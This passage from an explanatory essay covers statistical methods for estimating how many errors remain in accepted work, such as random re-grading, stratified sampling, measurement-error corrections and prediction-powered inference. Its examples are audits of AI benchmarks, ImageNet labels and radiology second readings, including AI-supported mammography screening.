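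Some defects hide others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound already covers hidden defects, because users can't reach one without first getting past the defect in front of it. This is right for the program as it stands, but the bound may not hold after a repair. If 300 of 1,000 testers try to open a payment page and a crash stops all of them, fixing the crash exposes about 30% of users to a page nobody has tested. The company would then need to collect new data.

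Errors that users don't notice are a more serious problem for reviewed work. A crash triggers a report, but a wrong figure in an answer may go unnoticed. If every reader accepts the figure, the error never enters the data, and s/n can approach zero while the error remains in use.

### When a better detector arrives

A discovery curve also depends on the search method. In the earlier example, testers were finding one of the 5,000 rare faults every two weeks. If they switched to a tool that finds these faults 100 times as fast, they would find about 50 in the first week, as many as in the first week of the project. The old curve was flat because the old method had found nearly everything it could find easily. In the second week with the new tool, they would expect about 49 finds. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, so they couldn't yet estimate how many faults were left.

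Something similar happened in software security in 2026, when newly recorded flaws rose far faster than expected. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the new finds to searches using AI. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, and found that AI was also changing the types of flaws people discovered (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

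The security organization FIRST predicted 66,000 flaws for all of 2026, 37% more than the 2025 count, but the actual number passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

Part of the increase comes from new software released in 2026, and more people may also have been looking for flaws. But AI tools also find flaws in existing programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, along with others that nobody had planted. A program could therefore still contain many flaws after older tools have stopped finding them.

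The new finds don't seem to be mostly trivial, either. Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, although attackers may not have had time to exploit the most recent ones. The yearly totals also can't show how many flaws remain, because they don't include how much searching was done. A discovery curve needs a consistent measure of effort, and an hour of searching with the new tools is not equivalent to an hour with the old ones.

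## How should experts re-grade a sample of accepted work?

The most direct way to estimate how many accepted outputs are wrong is to have experts re-grade a random sample of them, with more time, better tools or more knowledge than the first reviewers had. If they find that 12 of 400 outputs are wrong, the estimated residual error rate is 3%.

### Why the first reviewers don't matter

This estimate needs no assumption about the first reviewers. Even if they were careless, conferred with each other or all missed the same errors, every accepted output has the same chance of entering the sample. If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, then on average 3% of the sample will be wrong.

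The method needs a complete list of accepted outputs and a random draw from it. The 400 most recent outputs, or the 400 quickest to check, could have a very different error rate from the whole list. The method also needs experts who recognize errors when they see them, which is harder to guarantee.

If a share p of a sample of n outputs is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

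or 1.7 percentage points for 12 wrong outputs in 400. The size of the batch hardly affects this margin, so 400 outputs are almost as informative about a million as about 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many gradings. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* judged 26% of 100 approved labels wrong, and a random sample of that size has a margin of about 9 points.

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) applied the method to bug reports that AI models had screened out, not to accepted outputs. The goal was to find faults in which AI software loses track of the data it is working on. The models excluded 6,729 of 7,509 public reports. Two people independently checked a random sample of 600 excluded reports and found four that described such a fault. Scaling up gives 6,729 × 4/600, or about 45 wrongly excluded reports, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111.

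More than 99% of the exclusions were therefore correct, but a low error rate in a very large group can still mean many missed faults. People confirmed only 264 such faults among the records that the models had kept, so the models had missed about 45 of 309, or 15%.

### No errors in 300

Li and colleagues drew their 600 records in three batches of 200, which contained 0, 3 and 1 wrongly excluded records. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have estimated that the models had missed nothing.

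A sample without errors can only give an upper limit. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is approximately

p = 3 / n.

By the rule of three, finding no errors in a sample of 300 outputs means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of 200 with no errors, the limit is 1.5%, which would have allowed up to about 100 wrongly excluded records in Li and colleagues' case.

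To show that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong, experts must grade about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. Finding one error in a sample of 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. These limits don't hold if a team keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors. If the true error rate is 1%, a single sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, but the chance that at least one of ten such samples contains none is about 40%.

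### Sampling risky outputs separately

Suppose a company flags 1,000 of its 10,000 accepted outputs as more likely to be wrong, perhaps because they are long, they cover difficult subjects, or a critique model detected a possible problem. The other 9,000 are unflagged. Experts re-grade a random 200 from each group, or stratum, and find 60 errors in the flagged sample and 4 in the unflagged sample.

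| Stratum | Outputs | Re-graded | Wrong | Rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 300 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 64 | 4.8% | 480 |

The overall rate is not 64/400, or 16%, because the experts checked a much larger share of the flagged outputs. Each stratum has to count in proportion to its size. If W₁ and W₂ are the strata's shares of the batch and p₁ and p₂ are their error rates, the estimate is

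W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ = 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048.

Its variance is

W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Here this gives a 95% margin of about 1.9 points, so the rate is probably between 2.9% and 6.7%. (Allowing for the fact that the experts checked a fifth of the flagged outputs would make the margin very slightly smaller.)

Over a third of the estimated errors are in the unflagged group, which looked safe. That group also accounts for 88% of the variance, because each of the four errors found there represents 45 outputs. The usual margin of error is unreliable with so few errors, so an exact calculation is better. It gives a range of about 50 to 450 errors in the group.

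It would have been better to grade more of the unflagged outputs. The variance is smallest when each stratum's sample is proportional to

N√(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of outputs in the stratum. Jerzy Neyman popularized this rule in 1934. In the example it assigns 107 gradings to the flagged group and 293 to the unflagged one.

| Design | Flagged outputs graded | Unflagged outputs graded | Margin of error |
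|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample of the whole batch | about 40 | about 360 | ±2.1 points |
| Separate samples in proportion to size | 40 | 360 | ±1.9 points |
| Equal samples | 200 | 200 | ±1.9 points |
| Optimal allocation | 107 | 293 | ±1.7 points |

The improvement is larger than it looks, because a single random sample would need about 620 gradings to match the optimal design's 400. If one kind of output takes longer to grade, the rule also divides its weight by the square root of the grading time, so outputs that take four times as long get half the weight.

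The rule depends on the error rates that the experts are trying to estimate, so someone has to guess them or run a small pilot. If the pilot finds no errors in the unflagged group, the rule would assign that group no gradings. A cautious guess, such as the upper limit from the rule of three, is safer. A bad guess or a bad way of flagging outputs makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as experts check a random sample from every stratum.

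### Checking only the suspicious items

Companies often check only the outputs that look suspicious, because that finds more errors per hour. In the example, they would find that 30% of flagged outputs are wrong. Applying that rate to the whole batch would predict 3,000 errors when there are about 480, while assuming that all unflagged outputs are correct would miss 180 of them.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks for testing AI systems, is a prominent example of such an audit. Each task asks for a fix to a real software problem and comes with automatic tests that check whether the fix works. The tasks are test items rather than model outputs, but people had reviewed and accepted all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers examined 1,699 candidate tasks, with three people checking each. The company discarded any task in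 which at least one of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the candidates, and the 500 came from the rest.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In one task, the tests rejected correct solutions that didn't name a function "get_annotation", although that name wasn't in the instructions.

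At least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed, because the audit found 82 flawed tasks in the set of 500. The audit gives no estimate for the other 362 tasks, and if all of them are flawed, the overall rate is 88.8%. The 59.4% rate almost certainly doesn't apply to the full set, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model fail.

The opposite kind of flaw, a test that accepts wrong solutions, would be more common among the other 362 tasks. Such a test makes a task easier to pass, so selecting failed tasks tends to miss it. Checking the failed tasks made sense for OpenAI's purpose, which was to learn why progress on the benchmark had slowed. To estimate the overall rate, its engineers would also have needed a random sample of the rest. If they had checked 100 of the 362 and found ten flawed, the estimate for the whole set would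 have been about 24%, with a margin of error of less than 4 points.

In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 questions and answers in a test of how well AI systems read long documents, after examining questions where one system's confident answer differed from the official key. Ten of the corrections concerned a document that the benchmark had distributed under the wrong filename. Zhang says that the error rate for the full test remains unmeasured because nobody has audited a random sample. The search would miss any question where the system gave the same wrong answer as the key.

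### Two figures for Humanity's Last Exam

Experts can report different error rates even when they examine the same kind of material. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions. It found that about 29% had answers that published research showed to be incorrect or misleading.

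The benchmark's developers report a lower figure. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. The developers had students from leading American universities solve a sample of questions in full, removed or revised questions throughout the benchmark with problems like those found, and then audited a second sample. The paper gives the sample size as 200 questions per round, but the earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives 300. A random sample of 200 would put the rate between roughly 10% and 20%.

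The 15.4% covers all subjects. The figure to compare with FutureHouse's 29% is the developers' disagreement rate for biology, chemistry and health, which was about 18%. That rose to 25% when they counted a question as faulty if even one expert disagreed with its answer. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how each group decided that an answer was wrong, rather than from how well it checked the answers.

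There are reasonable arguments for both approaches. Some questions rely on unpublished laboratory experience, so an answer can conflict with the literature and still be right. In several cases, one expert knew of an old paper that the others had missed. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so a reviewer may not find a source that proves the answer. But the developers let question writers respond to criticism, and those writers had competed for prizes and co-authorship. A writer who argues well could persuade the auditors to keep a bad answer.

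*HLE-Verified* (2026) separates faults in a question, in its answer and in the written solution. Solution faults include unnecessary steps that don't affect the conclusion. Counting those as errors would raise the error rate without changing any AI system's score. The disagreement over biology and chemistry matters less for the full benchmark, because biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of the questions. Raising the error rate in those subjects from 18% to 29% would raise the overall rate by about 2 points.

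### Why "hard" questions so often have wrong answers

The way developers chose the questions helps explain why so many official answers were wrong. Several AI models tried each question before people reviewed it. Questions with short written answers went on to review only if no model matched the official answer, and multiple-choice questions only if at most one did. A model that answered correctly would not match a wrong official answer, so questions with wrong official answers were more likely to pass this filter.

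Suppose that writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of those remain. If the models never match a wrong official answer, all 50 bad questions remain too, and they make up 21% of the new set instead of 5%. If the models solved 90% of the sound questions, the share would be 34%.

For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. If nearly every question with a wrong answer passed, an error rate of less than 3% among the attempts would have been enough to produce a 15% error rate among the questions that passed. This estimate is rough, because contributors could revise and resubmit questions, and people reviewed those that passed the filter. But Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a written solution if it would take them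 more than five minutes.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the same effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, and 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the more recent relabelling. Guo then ran 66 image-recognition programs. All 66 disagreed with the original label on the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear human verdict had a wrong label.

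The share of wrong labels after a filter is

θ = πc / f,

where π is the share before the filter, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that pass it, and f is the share of all images that pass it. A filter that removes correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones raises θ. In this case, f was about 4% and c was about 21%, so about four fifths of the wrong labels were outside the suspicious group. Of the images that at least one program got "right", about 9% had a wrong label. An audit of only the 1,892 suspicious images would have found a very high error rate and missed most of the errors.

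Guo found that a formula could often predict the error rate after a filter from how few images passed it. For image-recognition programs of a different type, the predictions were off by an average of 2.4 points. They were much less accurate for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs. The formula predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 programs got wrong would be mislabelled, but people who relabelled them found that 67% were. Guo therefore recommends checking a sample of the images that pass a filter before applying the formula to a new collection.

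### When the experts are wrong

Experts also make mistakes. Suppose they reject a share R of wrong outputs (their recall) and a share F of correct ones. If the true error rate is p, the rate they report should be about

q = pR + (1 − p)F.

Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q − F) / (R − F).

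When errors are rare, false alarms matter most. The table applies the correction to the 4.8% from the stratified example, assuming that experts catch 80% of wrong outputs in both groups:

| Correct outputs that experts reject | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | less than zero |

A negative result means the assumed error rates are inconsistent with the experts' verdicts, either by chance or because the assumed rates are wrong. Applying the correction requires measuring R and F on outputs with known answers, and a small test adds a lot of uncertainty.

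Guo needed this correction for ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that an earlier program could not classify. One person relabelled a sample of its sketches and other images from outside ImageNet, without seeing any AI verdicts, and judged 41% of the original labels wrong (95% interval 33% to 48%). In a separate test with known answers, the same person had caught 10 of 14 wrong labels and raised no false alarms. Dividing 41% by 10/14 gives a corrected rate of 57%, with a wider interval of 40% to 90%.

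The annotator raised no false alarms, but this is also weak evidence because the test had only about 14 correctly labelled images. By the rule of three, the annotator might still wrongly reject up to about a fifth of correct labels. A false-alarm rate of 10% would lower the corrected figure to about 50%.

The correction can fail badly when R and F are measured on different material from the sample being corrected. Guo also used two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On random ImageNet images, the judges caught 47% of wrong labels and rejected about 3% of correct ones. On images that eight recognition programs had all got wrong, they caught 66% and rejected about 14%. They rejected 40% of all labels in this second group, while 51% were actually wrong. Correcting the 40% with the rates from random images would give about 85%, which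 is much further from the true figure than the uncorrected estimate.

Guo's attempt to correct the judges' results for ImageNet-A, another set of difficult images, failed in the other direction. The judges called 4% of the labels wrong, and corrections based on four sets of ImageNet images lowered this to between 0% and 3%. But the human annotator, who could not decide about 60 of the 200 images, found errors in 14 of the other 140 labels (10%). The judges had caught only one of those 14. The error rate across all 200 images would be 7% if the 60 undecided labels were all correct and 37% if they were all wrong. Leaving out unclear cases can therefore hide more uncertainty than the usual margin of error includes.

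### Settling disagreements

A common way to reduce mistakes is to have two experts grade each output independently, then settle their disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person, a process called adjudication. In Li and colleagues' audit, the two reviewers agreed on 592 of 600 records (98.7%). High agreement alone doesn't show that reviewers caught the errors, because two reviewers who never noticed any fault would have agreed on all 600.

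The eight disagreements outnumbered the four faults in the final count. If the reviewers had decided that all eight records described a fault, the estimated number of missed faults would have been at least 90 instead of 45. When errors are rare, an audit should report how many disagreements there were and how the experts settled them.

Adjudication can also make an estimate too low if it covers only reported errors. In OpenAI's audit, the second team rechecked tasks that an engineer had flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover flaws that all the engineers missed. This is one reason to treat the 59.4% as a minimum. Counting an output as wrong whenever any expert objects can make the estimate too high. If three experts each independently reject 5% of correct outputs, about 14% of correct outputs will get at least one rejection. To measure both kinds of mistake, adjudicators should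 recheck some outputs that everyone accepted as well as those that someone rejected. Even then, they can't correct mistakes that they share with the first experts.

### Adding many model verdicts to a few expert ones

Expert gradings are expensive, while a language model can check every output cheaply. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a small random sample of expert verdicts to correct a large number of model verdicts. If a verdict of "wrong" counts as 1 and "right" as 0, the estimated error rate is

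(average model verdict on all outputs) + (average of expert verdict minus model verdict in the sample).

Suppose a model marks 10% of all accepted outputs as wrong. If it also marks 10% of the random sample as wrong and experts mark 4.8%, the average difference is −5.2 points and the corrected estimate is 4.8%. In practice, the model's rate in the sample will differ slightly from its rate on the whole batch, and the method adjusts the experts' figure by this difference. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, because the correction comes from a random sample of the outputs the company wants to measure. The correction applied to Guo's judges went wrong for ImageNet-A because it used error rates from other images.

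A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. If the flags in the earlier batch of 10,000 outputs are a model's verdicts, 700 of its 1,000 flags are false alarms and it misses 180 errors. With 400 expert gradings, the basic formula then has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the experts' verdicts alone. A later version of the method multiplies the model's verdicts by a number chosen to minimize the variance. The best number here is 0.28, the difference between the 30% error rate among flagged outputs and the 2% rate among the others. This reduces the margin to 1.9 points, the same as sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately in proportion to the size of each group.

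More accurate models help more. A model that caught 80% of the errors and rejected only 1% of correct outputs would make 400 expert gradings as informative as about 960. Guo's judges were less accurate, catching about 15 of 32 wrong labels and rejecting 7 correct ones on 292 random ImageNet images. If they had judged the whole collection, the 292 human verdicts would have been as informative as about 350 with the basic formula and about 400 with the adjusted version.

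Prediction-powered inference treats the experts' verdicts as correct. Guo's annotator missed 29% of the errors in the test with known answers. If experts miss the same share and raise no false alarms, the estimate will be 29% too low, however many outputs the model checks.

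## What have second readings in radiology found?

Researchers can check radiologists' judgement in an unusual way, because a patient's later health sometimes shows whether disease was present on an earlier scan. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that hospitals keep almost every scan, so others can re-read it years later, while most other medical decisions are harder to revisit. If a tumour appears two years after a radiologist passed a scan as normal, researchers can look for it on the original scan.

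Studies of radiology errors use three main designs. In blind second reading, another radiologist reads routine scans without knowing the first radiologist's conclusion, which measures how often readers disagree. In re-reading after a diagnosis, radiologists review the earlier scans of people who turned out to be ill and measure how many showed signs of disease. Screening programmes also track interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening but before the next one is due. The number of interval cancers depends on both how many cancers readers missed and how many grew after the scan.

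### Chest films around 1950

*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes a study in which five experts independently read chest films of 1,256 people for signs of tuberculosis. One expert called 50 films positive and another called 100. When one reader later went through the same films again, 22% of the films they called positive were ones they had missed the first time. Nobody knew who had the disease, so Yerushalmy counted a film as positive if at least three of the five experts had called it positive, which gave 61 positive films.

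L. Henry Garland, a radiologist in California, drew wide attention to such results in a series of articles beginning in 1949. He reported that experienced radiologists missed disease in about 30% of the chest films that showed it and saw disease in about 2% of those that did not. They also disagreed with their own earlier readings about 20% of the time.

The 30% is the share of abnormal films that readers missed, so it corresponds to a recall of 70%, not to a residual error rate. Garland gives an example in which a reader checks 100 films, misses three of the ten abnormal ones and raises two false alarms. The reader has then passed 91 films, three of them abnormal, so the residual error rate is 3.3%.

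*A Controlled Evaluation of Mass Surveys for Tuberculosis and Heart Disease* (Enterline and Kordan, 1958) reports on 208,555 chest films from public surveys in Los Angeles and Dallas, which physicians re-read three to five years later. The original readers had passed 200,911 of them. The second readers called 3,638 of these abnormal, and a radiologist confirmed 2,772, so the original readers had missed an abnormality in about 1.4% of the films they passed. In total, both sets of readers, or one set and the radiologist, judged 9,925 films abnormal. The original readers had missed 28% of these.

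Even 28% is probably too low, because it leaves out abnormalities that both sets of readers missed. The overlap formula for two proofreaders gives an estimate of about 2,200 of these, which would raise the original readers' miss rate to 41%. If some abnormalities were hard for everyone to see, the true rate would be higher still.

Many of the missed abnormalities were not urgent. The radiologist thought that 973 of the missed films showed tuberculosis, but judged the disease probably active in only 18 of them and could not tell in another 125. To see whether detection helped patients, Enterline and Kordan compared deaths over the next few years. After adjustment for age, sex and race, 4.73% of people with missed signs of tuberculosis died, compared with 3.13% of those whose signs the original readers had caught. However, tuberculosis was the underlying cause of only one of the 97 deaths in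 the two groups, so how much of the difference came from the missed diagnoses is unclear.

### Visible in retrospect

Re-reading earlier scans after a diagnosis gives much higher miss rates. In the Mayo Clinic's lung screening project, 90% of the peripheral cancers (those in the outer parts of the lungs) had been visible on earlier X-rays. Brady cites this 1983 result and adds that one cancer had been visible 53 months earlier.

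This doesn't mean that the radiologists should have caught 90% of those cancers earlier, because someone who knows where a tumour later appeared can look straight at that spot and recognize a faint shadow as its beginning. Brady calls this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe wrongly that they would have predicted it. In a 1993 study of women with breast cancer, radiologists found signs of cancer on 41% of the earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) when they read them blind, and on 75% when they knew about the later diagnosis.

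Selecting only people who became ill also hides how many healthy people radiologists would recall if they were more suspicious. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 people have an early cancer, and that 45 of the 50 have a faint shadow on their scan. Suppose also that 10% of the healthy people, another 995, have a similar shadow. Looking back at the 50 patients, researchers would find that 90% of the cancers had been visible. But a radiologist who saw one of these shadows at the time would have known only that it had about a 4% chance of being cancer. Passing some of them might have been reasonable, since following up every shadow would mean recalling 1,040 people to find 45 cancers.

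Mixing in normal scans helps keep reviewers from assuming that every scan shows cancer. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, gave three radiologists 242 mammograms from Swiss women who later had interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. The analysis covers the 119 cancer cases that an AI system could also read. The radiologists discussed 64 of these at a joint meeting and recommended further tests for 37, or 31% of the 119. Subelack and colleagues call these 37 cancers "potentially missed".

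Even this figure may be too high for ordinary screening, because people are more willing to report a target when targets are common. Almost three quarters of the scans in the full set came from women with interval cancers, whereas fewer than one in 100 women has cancer in a normal screening round.

In some of the missed cases, radiologists had noticed something at the original screening. They had discussed 23 of the 37 cases at a joint meeting, and 15 of the women had received further tests, in some cases a biopsy. A second reading would not necessarily have helped these 15, because doctors had investigated and still not found the cancer.

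The share of cancers missed also depends on how reviewers classify minimal signs. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) covers 46 interval cancers that followed three-dimensional mammograms. Radiologists who knew about the diagnoses judged that eight of the earlier scans (17%) were clear misses, 19 (41%) had minimal signs, and 19 (41%) showed no cancer. Counting minimal signs as misses raises the share of cancers missed from 17% to 59%.

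### Why routine peer review finds so few errors

Many American radiologists take part in RADPEER, a quality programme in which someone reading a patient's new scan also rates a colleague's report on an earlier one. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, tested a similar system in Canadian outpatient clinics. Ten radiologists reviewed 1,705 reports and disagreed with 12 (0.7%), and they considered ten of those 12 disagreements serious. Other studies that used the same rating scale found disagreement rates of 2.9% to 4.4%, still far below Garland's 30%.

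Part of the gap arises because routine reviews include many normal scans in the denominator, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. If radiologists missed 30% of abnormalities and reviewers caught every miss, a disagreement rate of 0.7% would mean that only about 2% of the scans were abnormal, which seems too low for general clinics.

Reviewers are also likely to miss some of the same errors as the first reader, partly because they can see the original report. In a breast-screening study described in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the programme caught 75.5% of cancers when second readers knew the first reader's decision and 83.1% when they didn't. Hiding the decision also raised the share of women recalled for more tests from 2.9% to 3.3%.

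O'Keeffe and colleagues discuss other reasons for the low rates. Radiologists may be reluctant to criticize colleagues. In one programme, some reviewers wrote minor criticisms in the comments but still scored the report as full agreement. Busy reviewers may also skip the most complex scans. In the Canadian test, software chose the cases at random, but the radiologists left 24% of them unreviewed, and one radiologist left 74%.

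None of the disagreements concerned the 385 mammograms in the sample. This offers limited reassurance because interval cancers are rare. In the Swedish trial described below, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women after ordinary screening. At that rate, 385 mammograms would include fewer than one such case on average, and reviewers might not be able to see the cancer even in retrospect.

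Disagreement rates also depend on who does the second reading and which scans they check. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) examined 46 studies outside screening and reported rates from 0.4% to 22%. At the low end, brain specialists who re-read 1,081 emergency head scans found four clinically significant errors. At the high end, specialists at a children's hospital had major disagreements with the original reports on 22% of 773 referred cases. Where a final diagnosis was available, the specialists' reading was more accurate in 90% of cases. Doctors may refer patients because their cases are difficult, so the 22% can't be applied to all scans of children.

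Counting every disagreement can also exaggerate the harm. In one of the reviewed studies, second readers disagreed with 30% of 512 reports on scans of injured patients, but the new reading changed the care of only 2.3% of the patients.

### AI re-reads the earlier scans

AI systems can re-read old mammograms without knowing what happened to the patient, which avoids hindsight bias. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran such a system on earlier mammograms from 429 Swedish women with interval cancers (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, the system gave 143 of them its highest risk score. But radiologists found that only 83 scans, or 19% of the total, had both visible signs of cancer and an AI mark in the right place. With a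 threshold strict enough to recall only 1% of women, that share would have fallen to about 5%.

Newer studies show the same trade-off on a larger scale. In the Norwegian data of *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025), the 10% of scans with the highest AI scores included 38% of those that preceded an interval cancer, and the top 1% included 8.1%. These figures don't account for whether the system marked the right part of the breast. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's AI system on British data from 115,973 women. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers and would have recalled 6.5% of all women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader.

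Location matters because an AI system can give a scan a high risk score but mark a site other than the cancer's. In the 2026 study of 46 interval cancers, the system gave 27 scans an intermediate or high risk score. It marked the site of the later cancer in 16 of these and a different place in the other 11. Counting only the scores would credit the system with finding 59% of the cancers instead of 35%.

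Scores above 50 out of 100 were also much more common in Subelack and colleagues' potentially missed cancers (51%) than in the cancers that radiologists could not see in retrospect (13%). About 13% of women without breast cancer also scored above 50, so at this threshold the system was no more likely to flag a cancer that radiologists could not see than to flag a woman without breast cancer.

### The Swedish trial

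A randomized trial can directly measure the effect of using an AI system, while re-reading old scans can't show whether radiologists would have dismissed its correct warnings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report such a trial, with about 106,000 Swedish women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

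| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly passes. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

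It may seem odd that sensitivity improved clearly when interval cancers did not. The explanation lies in how researchers calculate sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without. Together with the published rates, these imply the following approximate counts:

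| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total known cancers | 420 | 355 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so the group without AI probably had dozens more that were still undiagnosed. Chance may explain part of the difference. But if the group without AI also had 420 cancers, ordinary double reading caught 62% of them, not 73.8%. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and others might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The true sensitivity with AI may also be below 80.5%, because both groups could have had further undetected cancers.

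### Patients who never get the definitive test

Verification bias makes the sensitivity of mammography look higher than it is. Women with a suspicious mammogram get further tests, such as a biopsy, but women with a normal one usually don't. Doctors therefore learn of a missed cancer only if it is diagnosed later, and many missed cancers are left out of the sensitivity calculation.

Suppose radiologists read 1,000 scans and call 100 abnormal. All 100 patients get a definitive test, but only 90 of the other 900 do.

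| Radiologist's verdict | Tested, disease | Tested, no disease | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Normal | 4 | 86 | 810 |

Among the patients who got the test, radiologists caught 80 of 84 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. But if doctors chose the 90 at random, they represent all 900 patients with a normal reading. Four cases in 90 then become 40 in 900:

| | Tested patients only | Corrected |
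|---|---|---|
| Cases missed | 4 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80/84 = 95% | 80/120 = 67% |
| Specificity | 86/106 = 81% | 860/880 = 98% |

The bias makes specificity look too low, because most of the healthy patients whom radiologists correctly passed never get the test. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a general form of this correction in 1983. If radiologists call a share T of scans abnormal, a share D of those patients have the disease, and a share M of the patients they pass also have it, then

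sensitivity = TD / (TD + (1 − T)M).

In the example, the sensitivity is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or 67%. This estimate is imprecise because M comes from only four cases. The 95% interval for M runs from about 1% to 11%, which gives a sensitivity between 45% and 88%.

The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same reading, those who get the test are no more likely to be ill than those who don't. But doctors tend to test people who have symptoms. If only 1% of the 810 untested patients had the disease, radiologists would have missed about 12 cases in total, and their sensitivity would be 87%. Testing a random sample of patients with normal readings would avoid this problem, but a biopsy is hard to justify for someone who appears healthy.

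Screening programmes usually wait for missed cancers to appear, and the length of the wait affects the result. The British study followed women for 39 months and found that the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%. This can't be compared directly with the Swedish figure of 73.8%, which came from two readers and a follow-up of about two years. A longer follow-up reveals more of the cancers that readers missed, but it also includes more cancers that developed after the scan.

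## How many errors do critique models find in work rated flawless?

A language model can re-read accepted text or code much as an AI system re-reads old mammograms. A later diagnosis can show whether a warning about a mammogram was right, but text and code usually have no equivalent. People therefore check only the outputs that the model flags and count the errors they confirm, which takes much less work than re-grading everything.

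### From flags to an error rate

Suppose a critique model flags a share f of accepted outputs, and people confirm an error in a share c of the flagged outputs. Then a share f × c of all accepted outputs has a confirmed error. If the confirmations are correct, this is a lower bound on the residual error rate, because some of the unflagged outputs may also be wrong.

Estimating the rate itself requires the model's recall, r, which here is the share of wrong accepted outputs that it correctly flags. The confirmed errors are a share r of all the wrong outputs, so

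residual error rate = f × c / r.

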